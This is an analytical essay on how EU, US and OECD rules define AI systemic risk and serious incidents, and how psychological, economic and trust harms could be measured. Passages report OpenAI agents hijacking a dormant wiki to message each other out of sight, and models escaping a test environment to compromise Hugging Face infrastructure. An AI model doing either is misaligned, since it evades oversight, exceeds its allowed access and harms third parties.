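The EU's AI Act has one definition for the risks that developers of the most capable models must manage and another for the incidents they must report. Article 3(65) defines *systemic risk* as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the models' wide reach or their actual or reasonably foreseeable effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the value chain, from the developer to the businesses that build on its model and their customers.

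*AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (Foo, 2025) gives the Commission's shorter explanation, which refers to very advanced models that could have a significant impact on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. Either version can cover all three kinds of secondary harm without proof that more than 50 people were hurt. Widespread psychological illness affects public health, a bank run affects the market, and a collapse of trust in elections affects society as a whole.

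But the risk has to be specific to advanced capabilities, which could exclude some serious harms. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code for these models call this requirement the core of the definition. A crude hoax that an older model could have written just as well might not qualify, even if it caused a panic. A campaign that used a frontier model to hold convincing conversations with a million people would be more likely to qualify.

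The EU uses a number to decide which models to regulate, but that number measures computing power instead of harm. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. The same experts had expected the rules to cover only about 5 to 15 companies, and warned that hundreds of models could pass the compute threshold within a few years. Raising the threshold would reduce the number of regulated models, but it wouldn't clarify how much distress or economic disruption is too much.

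### What the Code of Practice adds

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, gives developers a way to comply with the EU AI Act's rules on systemic risk. The Code goes further than the Act in naming secondary harms. The examples in Appendix 1.1 include risks to public mental health, economic security and democratic processes.

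These examples closely match the three kinds of secondary harm, except that democratic processes are only part of institutional trust. People can stop believing their health ministry's advice on vaccines without losing confidence in elections. A signatory could still consider that loss of trust under public health, but the Code does not list trust in institutions as a separate harm.

Before treating an example in Appendix 1.1 as a systemic risk, signatories also have to consider the nature of the risk. Appendix 1.2.2 includes "compounding or cascading" among the characteristics that can contribute to a finding of systemic risk. A false rumor that causes a bank run, which then puts firms out of business, fits this description well. The Code treats harmful manipulation as a separate category that signatories must always assess. In California, by contrast, the spread of harm from one sector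 to another matters only if it adds casualties or property losses.

Signatories analyze each risk they identify, decide whether it is acceptable, and add safeguards if it is not. Measure 3.4 requires them to estimate the risk's probability and severity, but the estimate can be qualitative. A company could describe the possible effect on public mental health as "high" without estimating how many people would fall ill or for how long.

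This flexibility is useful because there is far less data on AI and public trust than on deaths from known poisons, and a precise-looking number could be little more than a guess. The Code also endorses the precautionary principle, especially for systemic risks that scientists do not yet have enough data to assess fully, so a signatory cannot ignore lost trust just because it is hard to measure.

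The disadvantage is that each company writes its own criteria for an acceptable risk. It has to describe and justify them and notify the EU's AI Office of its framework. But two companies could agree on the facts about the same threat to mental health and still reach opposite conclusions about whether to release a model. Without a shared figure, an official would have to challenge a company's reasoning instead of pointing to a limit it had exceeded.

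### Serious incidents

Article 3(49) defines a *serious incident* as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm: a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) notes that any one of these is enough and that the definition does not rank them by severity.

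Harm to one person's health is enough to meet the EU's threshold, which makes it look far stricter than California's, although the two have different purposes. SB 53's figure of more than 50 people also determines what developers must plan for, and some of its reporting rules apply to a single injury. For example, if a California developer lost control of its model, it would have to report a broken arm this caused but not a psychological breakdown, because the injury must be bodily.

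The Code's deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the harm. Under Measure 9.3, signatories have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, including mental health. Allowing the most time for mental harm makes some sense, since it can take a while to learn whether someone's distress will last. But it also means that regulators could learn of a mass panic nearly two weeks later than of a power failure.

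The definition does not fit general-purpose models neatly. It refers to an incident or malfunction of an AI system, but the developer of a general-purpose model may supply only the model that other companies build their systems on. AI-Regulation argues that applying the term to models contradicts the wording of Article 3(49). Even so, Article 55 of the Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office promptly, and OpenAI has already filed reports.

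One of these reports concerned a dormant German wiki that OpenAI's agents took over and used to message one another, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the event met the legal definition. Nobody died, no critical infrastructure failed, and messages on an abandoned website would be hard to describe as serious harm to property. The Commission has not said which provision OpenAI filed under.

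A company might file such a report to be safe, especially since reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing under the Code. Hennis also notes that the Code, unlike the Act, refers to "near misses", which signatories must take into account when they identify risks and update their safety frameworks. A forged evacuation order that officials caught before it harmed anyone could be useful evidence under this rule.

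Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, discuss a more damaging case. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bastians and Herbosch conclude that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Neither case involved mass distress or a loss of public trust, so neither shows how the Commission would treat those harms.

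### How far indirect harm extends

The words "directly or indirectly" could make the EU's definition of "serious incident" cover a great deal of secondary harm. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (September 2025) gives the most detailed official explanation of these words. It covers reporting for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or medical devices, and explicitly excludes reporting for general-purpose models. But both reporting duties use the term "serious incident", so the draft is the best available evidence of how the Commission might interpret it.

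Under the draft, an incident causes a harm if the harm "in its concrete form" would not, or probably would not, have occurred without the incident. Causation can be indirect, which the Commission describes as "secondary effects". This test is close to pure but-for counting. In one of the Commission's examples, an AI system misreads a medical scan, a doctor relying on the result chooses the wrong treatment, and the patient is harmed.

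Every example of indirect harm in the draft involves one AI system, one professional or organization that relies on its output, and usually one identifiable victim. None involves a rumor that passes through thousands of people before someone gets hurt. The but-for test could cover such a rumor, but the Commission may not have had anything like it in mind.

The draft also limits causation to cases in which people use the system for its intended purpose or misuse it in a reasonably foreseeable way. It excludes harm from users' unexpected mistakes. Whether it would exclude a hoax depends on how predictable the hoax was. Developers have known for years that people use language models to write disinformation, so it would be hard to call a forged news report unforeseeable.

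The draft is much clearer than SB 53 on psychological harm. It lists "serious psychological disease" as a form of serious harm to health, and a disease counts as serious if it keeps a person from significant life activities, including day-to-day functioning. This is close to the definition of a psychological casualty. Someone who needs hospital care for acute distress could qualify under a separate criterion, even without a lasting illness, but ordinary fear would not be enough.

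The draft makes economic disruption harder to count. It gives "disruption in social and economic activities" as an example of a serious disruption, but the disruption must affect critical infrastructure and be irreversible. The Commission's examples of irreversibility include contaminated soil, destroyed equipment that takes years to replace, and financial records that nobody can reconstruct. A week-long bank run could do enormous damage and still not count as irreversible, because the bank could reopen with its records intact.

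Secondary harms can also be counted as part of harm to property. Under the draft, officials should consider how a loss affects people's livelihoods and whether it has "ripple effects" on related operations. The draft also includes a numerical threshold, which is rare in the EU's approach. The damage, repair cost or loss in value should exceed 5% of the purchase price. Because this threshold is relative to the property's price, destroying a $500 laptop would count the same as destroying a $500 million factory. The threshold also does not apply to lost wages or trade.

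The draft mentions democracy only in connection with a "widespread infringement", a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several countries. It gives damage to the functioning of democratic institutions as an example of such harm. Such damage cannot make an event reportable by itself, but it can shorten the reporting deadline from 15 days to two if the event already qualifies as a serious incident on other grounds.

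The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports that industry has widely criticized the vague and undefined terms in Article 3(49), which the guidance was supposed to clarify. According to Latham & Watkins (2025), the Commission accepted comments on the draft until November 7, 2025, and planned to publish a final version that would apply from August 2, 2026. It is unclear whether the Commission has published the final version, which could change any of the draft's wording.

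The date matters much less now. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for some and August 2, 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Article 73 reporting applies only to high-risk systems, so it will probably have little practical effect before then. Developers of general-purpose models report under a separate duty, Article 55, which is already in use, as OpenAI's filings show.

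### The OECD's definitions

The EU based its incident rules partly on those of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD distinguishes an *AI hazard*, an event that could cause harm, from an *AI incident*, in which harm occurs. A *serious AI incident* involves a death or another serious harm from a list similar to the one in the AI Act.

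The OECD's list is slightly broader, as it includes serious harm to "communities" alongside property and the environment, and covers labor and intellectual property rights as well as human rights. The word "communities" could matter a lot for secondary harm. A false alarm that left a town's residents afraid of each other and unwilling to follow official advice might not damage any property, but it could plausibly be called a serious harm to a community.

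The OECD also has a category for the worst events, called *AI disasters*. AI-Regulation quotes the OECD's definition of an AI disaster as a serious AI incident that disrupts the functioning of a community or society and may test or exceed its ability to cope using its own resources. The effects can be immediate and local, or widespread and long-lasting.

This definition measures severity by comparing the harm with what a community can handle, rather than by a fixed number of casualties. A thousand people in urgent need of mental health care might overwhelm a rural county with two psychiatrists, while a large city could probably treat them. The definition therefore reflects the strain on hospitals and public services. But a developer that releases one model worldwide cannot know in advance which community will be affected, so the definition would be difficult to use as a threshold before release.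 The definitions also impose no duties of their own on developers.

### Figures in California, breadth in Europe

The table compares how the laws and codes treat each kind of secondary harm.

| | California, New York and Illinois | EU serious incident, as the draft guidance interprets it | EU Code of Practice, risk assessment | OECD serious AI incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological casualties | More than 50 people, if "serious injury" includes mental illness | One person with a serious psychological disease | Risks to public mental health, no figure | Serious harm to the health of one or more people |
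| Economic disruption | More than $1 billion in lost property; lost income probably does not count | Only through serious harm to property or irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Risks to economic security, no figure | Possibly, as serious harm to property or communities |
| Lost trust | Not mentioned | Not enough by itself | Risks to democratic processes, no figure | Possibly, as serious harm to communities |
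| Required link to AI | Material contribution, in a single incident involving listed conduct | Harm would probably not have occurred without the incident | Risk specific to the most capable models | Direct or indirect |

California's threshold is easy to check once everyone agrees on what counts, because an official can compare a list of 51 victims with the figures in the law. In Europe, an official can consider 100,000 people being too distressed to work, but the rules set no number at which a company must treat the risk as unacceptable.

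The two approaches would therefore need different changes to count secondary harm properly. The EU already names most of the relevant harms but has no units or figures for them. California has figures, but adding psychological casualties to its definition would achieve little by itself. If a person used a model to write a false warning and 10,000 people became seriously ill with fear, the law still wouldn't cover the event, because the model would have done nothing on the law's list.

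## Turning psychological casualties into a number

Even a law that clearly covered mass distress would need a way to count it. Officials could count the people who seek care, the people who meet the criteria for a diagnosis, or the years of healthy life lost. For the same event, one of these figures can be hundreds of times larger than another.

### The accident in Goiânia

Around the end of 1985, a private radiotherapy clinic in the Brazilian city of Goiânia moved to new premises and left behind a treatment machine containing radioactive caesium. In 1987 two people removed the part that held the caesium, thinking it might have scrap value, and broke it open while trying to dismantle it at home. A junkyard owner bought the pieces and noticed the material glowed blue in the dark. Friends and relatives came to see it over several days, and several families ended up with fragments the size of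 rice grains.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reports in *The Radiological Accident in Goiania* (1988) that 20 people needed hospital treatment, four of whom died within four weeks of admission, and that 28 people in total suffered radiation burns. Officials also set up a monitoring station in a stadium, which the IAEA later said screened more than 112,000 people over two months. Only 249 people had contamination on or inside their bodies.

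Goiânia's four deaths and 28 cases of burns add up to at most 32 people, which is below California's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The number of people screened at the stadium is more than 2,000 times that threshold. Goiânia could therefore count as a small disaster or an enormous one, depending on whether going to the stadium is evidence of psychological harm.

### People who seek care

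Clinics and hospitals keep records, so officials can often count within days how many people sought care. This makes the count useful for incident reports with short deadlines. But officials first have to decide what qualifies as care. In Goiânia, counting only hospital patients gives 20 people, while counting everyone screened gives 112,000.

The number of people screened reflects caution as well as harm. About 99.8% of them had no contamination, but they couldn't have known that beforehand, and getting checked was sensible. Some were probably terrified, while others may have gone calmly because a neighbor did, and the total counts them all the same way.

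The length of a queue also depends on what officials offer. A city that opens a free testing station and urges everyone to visit will record far more people than a city that opens none, even if residents are equally frightened in both. If a threshold counted everyone in the queue, a careful public health response would make an incident seem more severe.

The evacuation count from Goiânia has a similar problem. Officials evacuated 200 people from 41 houses, using radiation limits roughly a tenth of the lowest internationally recommended levels. The IAEA attributes these limits to political and social pressure. Some evacuees could probably have stayed home under the recommended levels, so the count partly reflects how worried the public was.

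Counting people who receive care can also miss people who are seriously ill. *Grading disorder severity and averted burden by access to treatment* (Santomauro, Purcell and colleagues, 2023) estimates that existing treatment prevents only 12.5% of the global health burden of anxiety disorders, and that the best treatment could prevent 71.1% if everyone with an anxiety disorder had access to it. Much of this gap comes from ill people who don't get effective treatment, many of whom would never appear in a clinic's records.

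### People who meet a diagnosis

A common objection to counting psychological harm is that normal fear is not an illness, and disaster researchers agree that it is not. Experts who advised the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) described fear during a disaster as natural, almost universal and harmless within limits, according to the *Strategic National Risk Assessment 2011* (2015), the unclassified record of the first US national risk assessment. In a review of research on the psychology of disasters, Bonanno, Brewin and colleagues (2010) found that often more than half of the people exposed have only transient distress, and that others recover within several months to two years.

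Experts have made large mistakes by underestimating this resilience. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, they greatly overestimated how many New Yorkers would suffer lasting distress, and some therapists used methods that later proved harmful to some patients.

Requiring a diagnosis excludes most ordinary fear. Researchers survey a sample of the population, by interview or established questionnaire, and check the answers against published criteria for conditions such as anxiety disorders and major depression. This takes longer than counting hospital visits, but it can find people who never sought help.

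Requiring a diagnosis also excludes some people with serious problems. The experts who advised DHS distinguished *disorder*, which meets specific diagnostic criteria, from *distress*, which may not meet them but can still impair daily life. A parent who can't sleep or work for two months after a false alarm might have too few symptoms for a diagnosis, but would still be a psychological casualty.

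A count of diagnoses also misses people whose existing illness gets worse. If an event worsened 10,000 cases of anxiety disorder from mild to moderate, the number of people with an anxiety disorder would not change.

The opposite error is to blame the event for illness that people already had. *Updated trends in the global prevalence and burden of mental disorders, 1990–2023* (2026), the latest analysis of mental illness from the Global Burden of Disease study (GBD), estimates that 1.17 billion people had a mental disorder in 2023. Any survey after a disaster will find many people who were ill before it, so researchers have to subtract this baseline.

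The COVID-19 pandemic shows how much the subtraction matters. In the same analysis, the estimated prevalence of anxiety disorders rose from about 3,890 people per 100,000 in 2019 to about 4,730 in 2020. That increase of roughly 840 is large for a single year, but attributing every case in 2020 to the pandemic would have overstated its effect more than fivefold.

Researchers must also decide which population to survey. In about 40% of the disaster research that DHS's experts summarized, at least a quarter of the people studied had a psychological disorder. Applying a rate of one quarter to the 249 people contaminated in Goiânia gives about 62 cases, while applying it to everyone screened gives 28,000. The higher figure is hard to believe, because published studies tend to focus on more devastating events and more vulnerable people, and most of those screened had not been exposed to the caesium.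 Deciding who had been exposed would be even harder for a false message that millions of people saw.

### Healthy life lost

Someone with mild anxiety for a month and someone with severe anxiety for two years each add one to a count of diagnoses. DALYs account for the difference. For an illness that doesn't kill anyone, the calculation is:

DALYs = people affected × disability weight × duration in years

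A disability weight measures how much health a condition takes away. IHME's *Global Burden of Disease Study 2021 (GBD 2021) Disability Weights* lists weights for 440 health states on a scale from 0 for full health to 1 for death. The weights come from surveys in which members of the public read short descriptions of two people's health and choose the healthier person. In other questions, they compare programs that save lives with programs that prevent disease, which lets researchers place the answers on the scale.

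Suppose a false alarm gives 100,000 people mild anxiety for half a year. The weight for mild anxiety is 0.03, so the loss is 100,000 × 0.03 × 0.5, or 1,500 DALYs. If one death counts as 30 lost years of healthy life, this equals 50 death-equivalents, which would fall just short of California's threshold if the law counted psychological harm. If the anxiety were moderate, with a weight of 0.133, the loss would be 6,650 DALYs, or about 222 death-equivalents.

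The table gives results for different levels of anxiety, each for 100,000 people over half a year. The weights are those that Santomauro and colleagues report, and the ranges reflect only the uncertainty in those weights.

| Condition | Disability weight | DALYs | Death-equivalents at 30 years per death | Range of death-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild anxiety | 0.030 | 1,500 | 50 | 30–77 |
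| Moderate anxiety | 0.133 | 6,650 | 222 | 152–310 |
| Severe anxiety | 0.523 | 26,150 | 872 | 603–1,128 |
| Average anxiety disorder in an Australian survey | 0.141 | 7,050 | 235 | 70–458 |

The same number of people, ill for the same length of time, can count as 50 death-equivalents or 872, depending on how severe the illness is. The ranges of the weights for mild and moderate anxiety don't overlap, so deciding how severe the cases are matters more than refining either weight.

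The weights for anxiety have been fairly stable. The 2010 edition of the GBD used the same weights for mild and severe anxiety and a slightly higher one, 0.149, for moderate anxiety. The 2023 edition attributes 55.4 million DALYs to 470 million cases of anxiety disorder, or about 0.12 per case. This suggests that 0.133 is a reasonable weight for a typical case and that 0.03 is much too low. But 0.133 applies only to people who have a disorder. For people who are frightened but have no disorder, even 0.03 may be too high, and half a year is certainly too long. For 100,000 people, a week at a weight of 0.03 would come to about 58 DALYs, or two death-equivalents.

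Changing the diagnosis can matter as much as changing the severity. In the 2010 edition, a mild episode of major depression had a weight of 0.159, more than five times that of mild anxiety. If doctors diagnosed all 100,000 people with mild depression instead, the total would rise from 50 death-equivalents to 265.

### Where the average comes from

Cases vary in severity, which a single weight for everyone doesn't capture. The GBD estimates how many cases are mild, moderate or severe from a 1997 survey of 10,641 Australian adults. Researchers convert each person's answers about their health into a total disability weight, then remove the part due to other illnesses. For example, if someone's total is 0.40 and their other conditions account for 0.25, the weight for anxiety is 1 − (0.60 ÷ 0.75), or 0.20. The researchers classify this case as moderate because 0.20 is closest to the weight for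 that level.

Other data and methods give different averages. *Estimating distributions of health state severity for the global burden of disease* classed 40.9% of people with anxiety disorders as mild, 18.5% as moderate and 12.3% as severe. The remaining 28.3% had no symptoms when surveyed. With the weights in the table, these shares give an average of about 0.10. *Adolescent anxiety and depression*, a study of 53,894 secondary school pupils in the Netherlands, found an average of 0.24 for anxiety, but did not subtract the effects of other illnesses. For 100,000 people over half a year, the two averages give about 169 and 400 death-equivalents.

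In the first of these distributions, severe cases make up only about an eighth of the people but account for nearly two-thirds of the lost health. After a mass panic, finding out how many people were severely ill would therefore be more useful than precisely counting everyone who was upset.

Access to treatment also changes the result. Santomauro and colleagues estimate that the Australian average of 0.141 would have been 0.188 without treatment and 0.056 if everyone had received the best treatment. The same false alarm could therefore cause more than three times as much harm in a place with no mental health care as in a place with excellent care. A developer that used the Australian average everywhere would probably underestimate the harm in poorer countries.

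### Duration and deaths

Duration is especially hard to estimate soon after an event. Nobody can know by the EU's 15-day reporting deadline whether distress will last six months, so an early DALY figure has to include a forecast.

A small group with lasting symptoms can raise that forecast considerably. DHS's experts estimated that four out of five people with significant distress after a disaster recover. Suppose that 80,000 of the 100,000 people have moderate anxiety for six months, and the other 20,000 have it for two years. Each group loses 5,320 DALYs, so the total is 10,640, or about 355 death-equivalents instead of 222.

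The calculation also leaves out suicides. In the GBD, anorexia nervosa is the only mental disorder that counts as an underlying cause of death, and suicide has its own category. A calculation of DALYs from anxiety and depression would therefore omit Puerto Rico's 38 additional suicides in the months after Hurricane Maria. An analyst would have to check how many of them the hurricane had caused and add those separately as deaths.

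For Goiânia, we know that 112,000 people were screened, but not how many became ill or for how long. If all of them had mild anxiety for half a year, they lost 1,680 DALYs, or 56 death-equivalents. If only one in a hundred became ill, but with moderate anxiety for the same period, the loss was about 74 DALYs, or between two and three death-equivalents. The accident's psychological toll could therefore have been smaller than the toll of its four deaths, or 14 times as large.

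### The US distress index

DHS tried a shortcut in 2011. It wanted to compare very different dangers, from floods to nuclear terrorism, and include psychological distress alongside deaths, injuries, economic losses, displacement and environmental damage. DHS's *Strategic National Risk Assessment* (2011) summarized the project for the public, and the longer record from 2015 sets out the method. Experts proposed a formula that estimates the number of people with significant distress from figures that DHS already had:

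Distressed people = familiarity factor × (5 × deaths + injuries and illnesses + ½ × people displaced)

Each death adds five distressed people, each injury or illness adds one, and every two people displaced add one. The weights reflect research that found losing a loved one to be the most severe of these experiences, followed by injury and then displacement. People count as displaced if they have to leave home for at least two days. The familiarity factor ranges from 1.0 for familiar events such as floods to 1.3 for unfamiliar or dreaded ones such as a chemical attack. A score below 50,000 is low, one above 1 million is high, and one in between is moderate.

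The experts also estimated how many people would have serious and *prolonged* distress. Since about one in five does not recover, they expected one such person for each death, for every five injuries, and for every ten people displaced. They called these people psychological casualties, a narrower definition than one that includes anyone whose daily life is impaired.

The index doesn't require a survey, and anyone can check its arithmetic. It also reflects the finding that the severity of a disaster usually matters more for mental health than its type. But DHS's experts urged extreme caution in using the results. They had not had time to test the weights thoroughly, and the formula leaves out how long distress lasts and whether people lose their jobs or savings.

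The method can also give strange results. An influenza pandemic scores 78 million, mainly because each of the estimated 77 million illnesses counts as a distressed person. Distress probably does not impair most flu patients' daily lives after they recover.

For Goiânia, the index gives about 163 distressed people, based on four deaths, 28 people with burns, 200 evacuees and the factor of 1.1 that DHS uses for accidental radiation releases. Counting all 249 contaminated people as injured raises this to about 406. Both figures are far below the 112,000 people who were screened. They might be closer to the number who became seriously distressed, but the index can't be used to check this because it has no input for people who were frightened but not injured, bereaved or displaced.

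The index's main weakness for measuring the effects of false reports is that it depends on deaths, injuries and displacement. If a forged warning terrifies a million people but nobody dies, gets hurt or leaves home for two days, the part of the formula in parentheses is zero, and multiplying it by a familiarity factor of 1.3 still gives zero. DHS also could not calculate the index for cyberattacks, because it had too little information about the deaths, injuries and displacement they would cause.

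A false report can still get a high score if people flee. DHS's best estimate for an accidental radiation release assumes that 150,000 people leave home, based on the Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania. These displaced people account for almost all of the release's score of 82,000. A hoax that displaced as many people for two days would score about the same as a real leak, but a hoax that kept them indoors, terrified, would score almost nothing.

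DHS knew that an event could matter mainly because of its psychological impact. For some kinds of events, it set no minimum for casualties or economic losses, so that the assessment could include events where both were small. But the index still estimated the psychological impact of these events from casualties and displacement. Scales that rate psychological impact separately from deaths and economic losses avoid this problem.

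To measure distress from a false report, researchers could survey people who received the message and similar people who did not, and find the share of each group whose distress impaired their daily lives. Subtracting the second group's rate from the first's would remove the baseline level of distress, and a second survey six months later would show how long the distress lasted. A developer assessing a model before release has no victims to survey, so it would have to estimate these rates from past false alarms and give a range instead of a single figure.

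## Measuring economic disruption and lost trust in institutions

Economic losses are already measured in money, so researchers don't have to survey the public to weigh them, as they do for anxiety. But it is hard to decide which losses to add together, because the same loss can appear in a factory's accounts, its suppliers' accounts, the national statistics and the stock market. Surveys can measure lost trust, but there is no accepted way to convert it into money or deaths.

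### Four kinds of economic loss

*Property damage* is the cost of repairing or replacing what an event destroys. *Business interruption* is the income a company loses while it can't operate normally, plus the extra costs of recovering. *Lost output* is the fall in what a whole economy produces, usually measured as gross domestic product (GDP). *Market losses* are falls in the price of assets such as shares, bonds or houses.

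Analysts can usually add property damage to losses from business interruption. If a fire destroys a $10 million machine, and the factory loses $3 million of income before a replacement arrives, the total loss is $13 million. The machine was worth $10 million because of the income it would have earned in later years, so adding that income too would count the machine twice.

Adding up companies' lost sales causes a similar error. Suppose a carmaker sells a car for $50,000 and spends $30,000 of that on parts. If it never builds the car, it loses $50,000 in sales and its suppliers lose $30,000. Those losses add up to $80,000, but the economy has lost only one $50,000 car. Counting only the value that each company adds gives the correct total of $50,000, with $20,000 from the carmaker and $30,000 from the suppliers.

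A fall in GDP already includes most losses from business interruption, so adding the two would count the same losses twice. GDP also includes offsetting gains at other companies. If a carmaker stops production and its customers buy from another domestic carmaker, GDP falls by less than the first carmaker loses. Property damage has to be counted separately, because GDP doesn't fall when a building burns down and can rise when builders replace it.

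Market losses are the easiest to count twice. A share price reflects the profits investors expect, so if an attack costs a company $500 million in profit and its market value falls by $500 million, the total loss is $500 million. If a forged report halves a share price for an afternoon, people who sell at the bottom lose money, and the buyers gain as much when the price recovers. Some sellers may lose their savings, but the economy as a whole loses almost nothing unless the fall causes lasting damage before it reverses, for example by forcing a lender to close.

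| Kind of loss | Can be added to | Overlaps with |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage | Income lost before a replacement arrives | Income the property would have earned after that |
| Business interruption | Property damage, and value lost at other companies | Lost GDP, and other companies' lost sales |
| Lost output (GDP) | Property damage | Business interruption |
| Market losses | Usually nothing | The lost profits that explain the fall in price |

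### The Jaguar Land Rover attack

The British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) stopped production for about five weeks after a cyberattack in August 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss* reports an estimate by the Cyber Monitoring Centre, an independent British nonprofit, that the attack cost the UK £1.9 billion ($2.55 billion) and affected more than 5,000 organizations. Most of the loss was output that JLR and its suppliers failed to produce. The total is more than twice California's $1 billion figure, but most of it would probably not qualify because the state's law counts only property.

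The Centre estimated that JLR's output fell by about 5,000 vehicles a week, according to NFDA's *Cyber attack on JLR triggers £1.9bn economic impact* (2025), a newsletter from a car dealers' association. It valued this loss at about £108 million a week, or £21,600 per vehicle. The valuation covers JLR's fixed costs and lost profit rather than its lost sales, which avoids counting suppliers' parts twice.

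These figures are uncertain. Retail Systems' *Jaguar Land Rover outage estimated as 'most damaging cyber event'* gives the Centre's range as £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, with more than half of the loss at JLR itself. It also cites other analysts who put the loss at only about £50 million a week. Plant Services' *Cyberattack monitoring group estimates Jaguar hack cost UK $2.5 billion* (2025) notes that the Centre used public financial, sales and supplier data and had no confirmed operational data from JLR. A later Computer Weekly report gives a count of almost 3,000 affected organizations and mentions a possible cost of up to £5 billion.

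The attack also showed up in national statistics. British vehicle manufacturing fell by 28.6% in September 2025, which took 0.17 percentage points off that month's GDP, according to the UK's statistics agency, the ONS. The UK produces roughly £250 billion of output a month, so this was a loss of around £425 million. Part of that loss came from restructuring at commercial vehicle plants, and most of the rest was already included in the Centre's £1.9 billion estimate. Adding the two figures would count much of the lost production twice.

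Early GDP estimates are also a poor measure of a single event's economic effect. The ONS first estimated that GDP fell by 0.1% in September, but two months later it revised this to growth of 0.1%. The revision was larger than the estimated effect of the fall in vehicle production. A severity threshold could easily have given different results with the two estimates.

Car production rose 25% in November as JLR's plants returned to normal, according to Zawya's *UK GDP grew more than expected in November boosted by JLR rebound*. This doesn't mean that JLR had made up its lost production. A factory that normally builds 5,000 cars a week and closes for five weeks falls 25,000 cars behind, and it can only catch up by building more than 5,000 a week after it reopens.

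The British government also guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to support JLR's suppliers. That money does not belong in the total, because a guarantee costs taxpayers money only if the borrower fails to repay, and even then it mostly moves the loss from the lender to the public.

### Grading events by cost and reach

The Cyber Monitoring Centre grades the severity of cyber events from 1 to 5. The grade depends on the total financial impact on the UK and the number of organizations that lose at least £1,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New UK Cyber Monitoring Centre Introduces 'Richter Scale' for Cyber-Attacks*. According to IT Brew's *UK's CMC to rank cyber incident severity* (2025), an event is in category 5 if it costs more than £5 billion and affects more than 136,000 organizations. The JLR attack was in category 3.

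To grade an event, the Centre's staff collect press reports, poll businesses, and get data on problems such as canceled flights and hospital procedures. They use this to model a lower and an upper cost. A committee of experts then challenges the assumptions and chooses the category. The Centre aims to publish within 30 days but did not commit to this for 2025. Its report on JLR came out about seven weeks after production stopped. A similar estimate for an AI incident would probably miss California's 15-day reporting deadline and have to follow in an amended report.

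The Centre includes lost business, recovery costs, ransom payments and effects on other companies. It leaves out fines, legal liability and apology payments, partly because they take time to emerge and partly because they often just move money from one party to another. A ransom does too, but if the criminals are abroad, the money leaves the British economy, and the Centre is measuring losses to that economy.

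The Centre also excludes effects on individuals, which can make a serious event look minor. Computer Weekly's *Cyber Monitoring Centre develops hurricane scale to count cost of cyber attacks* describes three events on which the Centre tested its method. Attackers exposed the personal data of around 64 million people through the file transfer service MOVEit, but the cost to the UK economy was close to negligible. An attack on the blood-testing company Synnovis delayed medical procedures and caused blood shortages in London, and the Centre put it in category 2. The highest grade of the three, category 3, went to an accident, a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike.

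Ciaran Martin, who chairs the committee, still regards the Synnovis attack as one of the most serious in recent British history because of its effects on people. The scale is therefore useful for measuring economic disruption but not other kinds of harm. For example, a hoax that terrified a million people but cost no organization as much as £1,000 would rate very low.

The Centre has also had to decide what counts as one event. It treated the spring 2025 attacks on the British retailers Marks & Spencer and Co-op as a single category 2 event costing £270 million to £440 million, but left out attacks on Harrods and other retailers at about the same time. In *A Category Three Cyber Hurricane*, Leiserson (2025) praises the Centre for explaining this choice. Publishing similar decisions could help clarify what AI laws and frameworks mean by a "single incident".

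Insurers helped set up the Centre because they wanted a clear way to define which disasters their policies cover. Leiserson suggests that governments could also use its categories to decide when to provide emergency aid. The categories would need adjusting before AI developers could use them, because category 5 starts at about $6.7 billion, while the threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework starts at hundreds of billions. The categories also describe events that have already happened, so developers can't use them to determine whether a model is safe to release.

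### Pricing a blackout

Analysts can estimate the cost of an event that hasn't happened by forecasting a physical loss and multiplying it by a price. For electricity, the price is the *value of lost load*, the cost to customers of each megawatt-hour (MWh) they need but don't get. The Alaska Center for Energy and Power's *Value of Lost Load (VOLL)* describes it as what customers would pay to avoid an outage, or what they would accept as compensation for one.

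Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at the AI safety organization Apollo Research used this method in a study of how people could lose control of AI. In one scenario, AI systems that manage power grids cause widespread blackouts while trying to balance supply and demand. The researchers assumed that 5% to 15% of electricity demand in the EU and the US would go unmet for three months.

| | Low case | High case |
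|---|---|---|
| Share of demand unmet | 5% | 15% |
| Electricity not delivered | 82 million MWh | 246 million MWh |
| Value per MWh | $10,000 | $15,000 |
| Total cost | $0.82 trillion | $3.69 trillion |

The midpoint is about $2.26 trillion. (The study gives the low case as $0.82 billion, but 82 million times $10,000 is $0.82 trillion.) The US and the EU together produce roughly $12 trillion a quarter, so the midpoint implies that losing a tenth of their electricity would do damage worth nearly a fifth of their quarterly output.

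The prices come from The Brattle Group's *Value of Lost Load Study for the ERCOT Region* (2024), a survey of electricity customers in the area served by the main Texas grid operator. The consultants asked customers to imagine eight outages that differed in season, time of day, length and warning. Households said whether they would pay to avoid each outage, and businesses estimated what each one would cost them. Responses came from 2,991 households and 1,711 businesses. Only 36 of the businesses were large, so the consultants added data from another survey in Texas.

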